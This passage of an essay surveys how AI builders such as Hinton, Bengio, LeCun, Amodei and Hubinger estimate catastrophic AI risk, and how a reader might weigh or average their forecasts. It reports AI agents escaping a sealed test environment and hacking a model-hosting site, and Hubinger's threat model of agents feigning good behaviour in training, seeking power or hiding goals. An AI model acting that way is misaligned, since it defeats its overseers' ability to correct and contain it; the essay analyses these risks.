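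Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but warning that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. This is a fair defence of the warning, but his percentage then lacks the precision of a forecast. He also pointed to AI agents that had recently broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Events like this are better evidence than his percentage, and the sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

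Bengio shares Hinton's concern. In 2023 he told Australia's public broadcaster that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His main argument is also about mechanism. An agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on and gains resources, so he thinks the danger comes from building agents at all. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. He has used METR's time-horizon curve to argue that the problem is urgent.

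LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that language models are a dead end, that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will build in objectives and safeguards and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines. His failed prediction about the table weakens only the first of these arguments.

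Amodei relies on trends for timing more openly than anyone else here. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if the decade-long exponential continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He does not use trends to judge how such AI will behave, and he distrusts arguments from first principles. He thinks people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a neat story turns out to be wrong.

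Amodei disputes the argument that training on many tasks must teach an AI to seek power because power helps with almost every task. He objects that it assumes a single-minded system, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. He still considers the danger real, because models already behave in strange, unplanned ways, a few of which could be both persistent and destructive. By September he was calling the exponential growth a warning sign and saying "We need to slow down", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

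Experience building AI does not lead people to agree about its risks, even within Anthropic. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that current models are pretty well aligned but the hard problems have not arrived yet. People can still read and understand what today's models do, and misbehaving models have been easy to catch, partly because they write out their bad reasoning. Neither will necessarily be true of systems smarter than their overseers.

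Hubinger had given probabilities in early 2024 for three ways that training could produce a catastrophic problem:

| Source of the problem | Chance of being catastrophic |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10%, lowered to 1–5% by late 2025 |
| Further training that brings out a harmful character the model learned from text | 10–15% |
| Training by reward on long real-world tasks, such as running a business | 20–25% |

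He worries most about the last. Rewarding an agent for success over months favours gathering money and influence, and an agent with long-term goals has a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changes those goals. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29% to 39%. His figure of more than 10% for extinction within a decade then implies that, if at least one occurs, there is at least about a 25% to 35% chance that it does so within the decade and people fail to contain it. This reconstruction is rough, because he gave the numbers at different times and "catastrophic" need not mean extinction.

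*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes much of the variation among experts to how hard they expect alignment to be. The post uses a scale of difficulty drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic that includes inventing the steam engine, flying to the Moon and settling P versus NP. Hubinger thinks it quite possible that alignment is about as hard as flying to the Moon. Trend curves don't show where alignment falls on this scale.

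Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks the danger lies in what developers choose to build. In August 2025 he warned that within two or three years developers could use existing methods to make systems that seem conscious but aren't, and that people would then campaign for the systems' rights. That November he said Microsoft would pursue a "humanist superintelligence", built for particular problems and kept within limits. He bases his two-to-three-year estimate on what current methods can do, and the rest of his argument is about how people will react and what companies should refuse to build.

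| Builder | View of the risk | Timing rests on | Danger rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% in the next few decades | Pace of recent progress | Mechanism: subgoals |
| Bengio | About 20% (2023) | Time horizons and other trends | Mechanism: agents with goals |
| LeCun | Dismisses it | Mechanism: limits of language models | Mechanism: intelligence without a wish to dominate |
| Amodei | Real, with good odds of avoiding it | Scaling trends | Observed behaviour, with distrust of theory |
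| Hubinger | Above 10% in ten years | Recent progress, including AI that improves AI | Mechanism, tested on current models |
| Suleyman | Depends on design choices | Existing methods | Social reaction and design |

Christiano's change of mind shows that someone can be roughly right that AI progress follows trends without knowing how safe the resulting systems will be. He had long expected gradual progress and thought people could make AI safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he said there was now "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

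### What a better record is worth

The simple average of the two invented forecasters' estimates, 20% and 1%, is 10.5%. If the worried forecaster has a better record and counts double, the average is (2 × 20 + 1) / 3, or 13.7%. The 2025 olympiad medal favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano by the same two-to-one ratio. A modest difference in record therefore moves the average by about three percentage points.

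The method of averaging affects the estimate more than the weights do. Some forecasters average odds instead of probabilities, by multiplying the odds and taking a root. Odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 99 then combine to about 1 to 20, or 4.8%, which is less than half the simple average of the two probabilities. Doubling the worried forecaster's weight raised the simple average by less than a third, and it raises the odds-based estimate to 7.9%. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right and nobody knows which, but averaging odds makes more sense if each has part of the evidence.

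Both calculations assume that the record applies to the whole estimate. If the worried forecaster's excellent record covers only timing, the relaxed forecaster should adopt the worried forecaster's 80% chance of capable AI but keep their own figures for the other two factors. That gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.6%, and raises the simple average from 10.5% to 10.8%. Doubling the worried forecaster's weight would have added about ten times as much, even though the record doesn't cover the other two factors.

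The factors are not fully independent, though, because people have less time to make AI safe if it arrives sooner. If that led the relaxed forecaster to raise the other factors to 15% and 30%, the result would be 3.6% and the average would be 11.8%.

A record of predicting how AI systems behave would count for more. If the relaxed forecaster adopted only the 50% chance of dangerous behaviour, the estimate would rise from 1% to 5% and the average to 12.5%. Few people have such a record, though Hubinger has the beginnings of one. He and his co-authors argued in early 2023 that models trained only to predict text would not turn into agents with goals of their own, and he reports that this has held so far. But this is only one prediction, and he can't yet say that it holds for long tasks.

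Some decisions don't depend on the exact estimate of risk. One sceptic in the 2023 project regarded even a 1% risk as high, and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The exact figure matters more when the money could be spent on another danger instead, as in Shah's example, or when a precaution is very expensive.

### Deferring, weighting and judging the arguments

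*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) defines deferring as adopting someone else's view over one's own, or instead of forming one. The case for deferring to builders is that they see new systems first and know things that outsiders can't check. Amodei's complaint about neat theories also has some merit, because builders see their expectations fail every week. But builders produce neat theories too, as LeCun did about the table. Anyone who defers to them must also choose among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who have similar credentials but disagree.

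Builders' companies also gain from seeming responsible and lose from seeming reckless, and people who think the work is too dangerous may never join them. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, their public statements understate their fears. Someone who joined a laboratory because AI seemed enormously important may instead overestimate the risk, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

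Weighting people by their track records avoids relying on credentials and works reasonably well for timing, where results come in every few months. As Gold objects, it fails where there are no results to score. It can also punish people for speaking, since a researcher who makes ten bold claims and gets six wrong looks worse than a careful colleague who said nothing. Ngo warned that when everyone defers to cautious people who are themselves deferring, the original thinkers lose all influence.

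A reader who judges the arguments directly can see which premise matters most and watch for evidence about it. Hubinger's argument, for example, implies that signs of hidden power-seeking should become more common as developers train models on longer tasks, and researchers can check whether they do. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* discusses the usual objection, that people who know little about a subject are also bad at judging their own reasoning about it. The 2023 project is more discouraging, because its participants were well informed and understood each other, yet their estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks of argument.

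A reader can weigh the evidence differently for each factor. Trends and forecasting records deserve the most weight on timing. On how systems will behave, the most weight should go to people who run experiments on models and say in advance what they expect to find, whether or not they work for an AI company. Builders' judgments deserve no extra weight on whether governments and companies would respond in time. Most of the 2023 project's questions resolve in 2030, and the organisers leave open how much the group that is right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.
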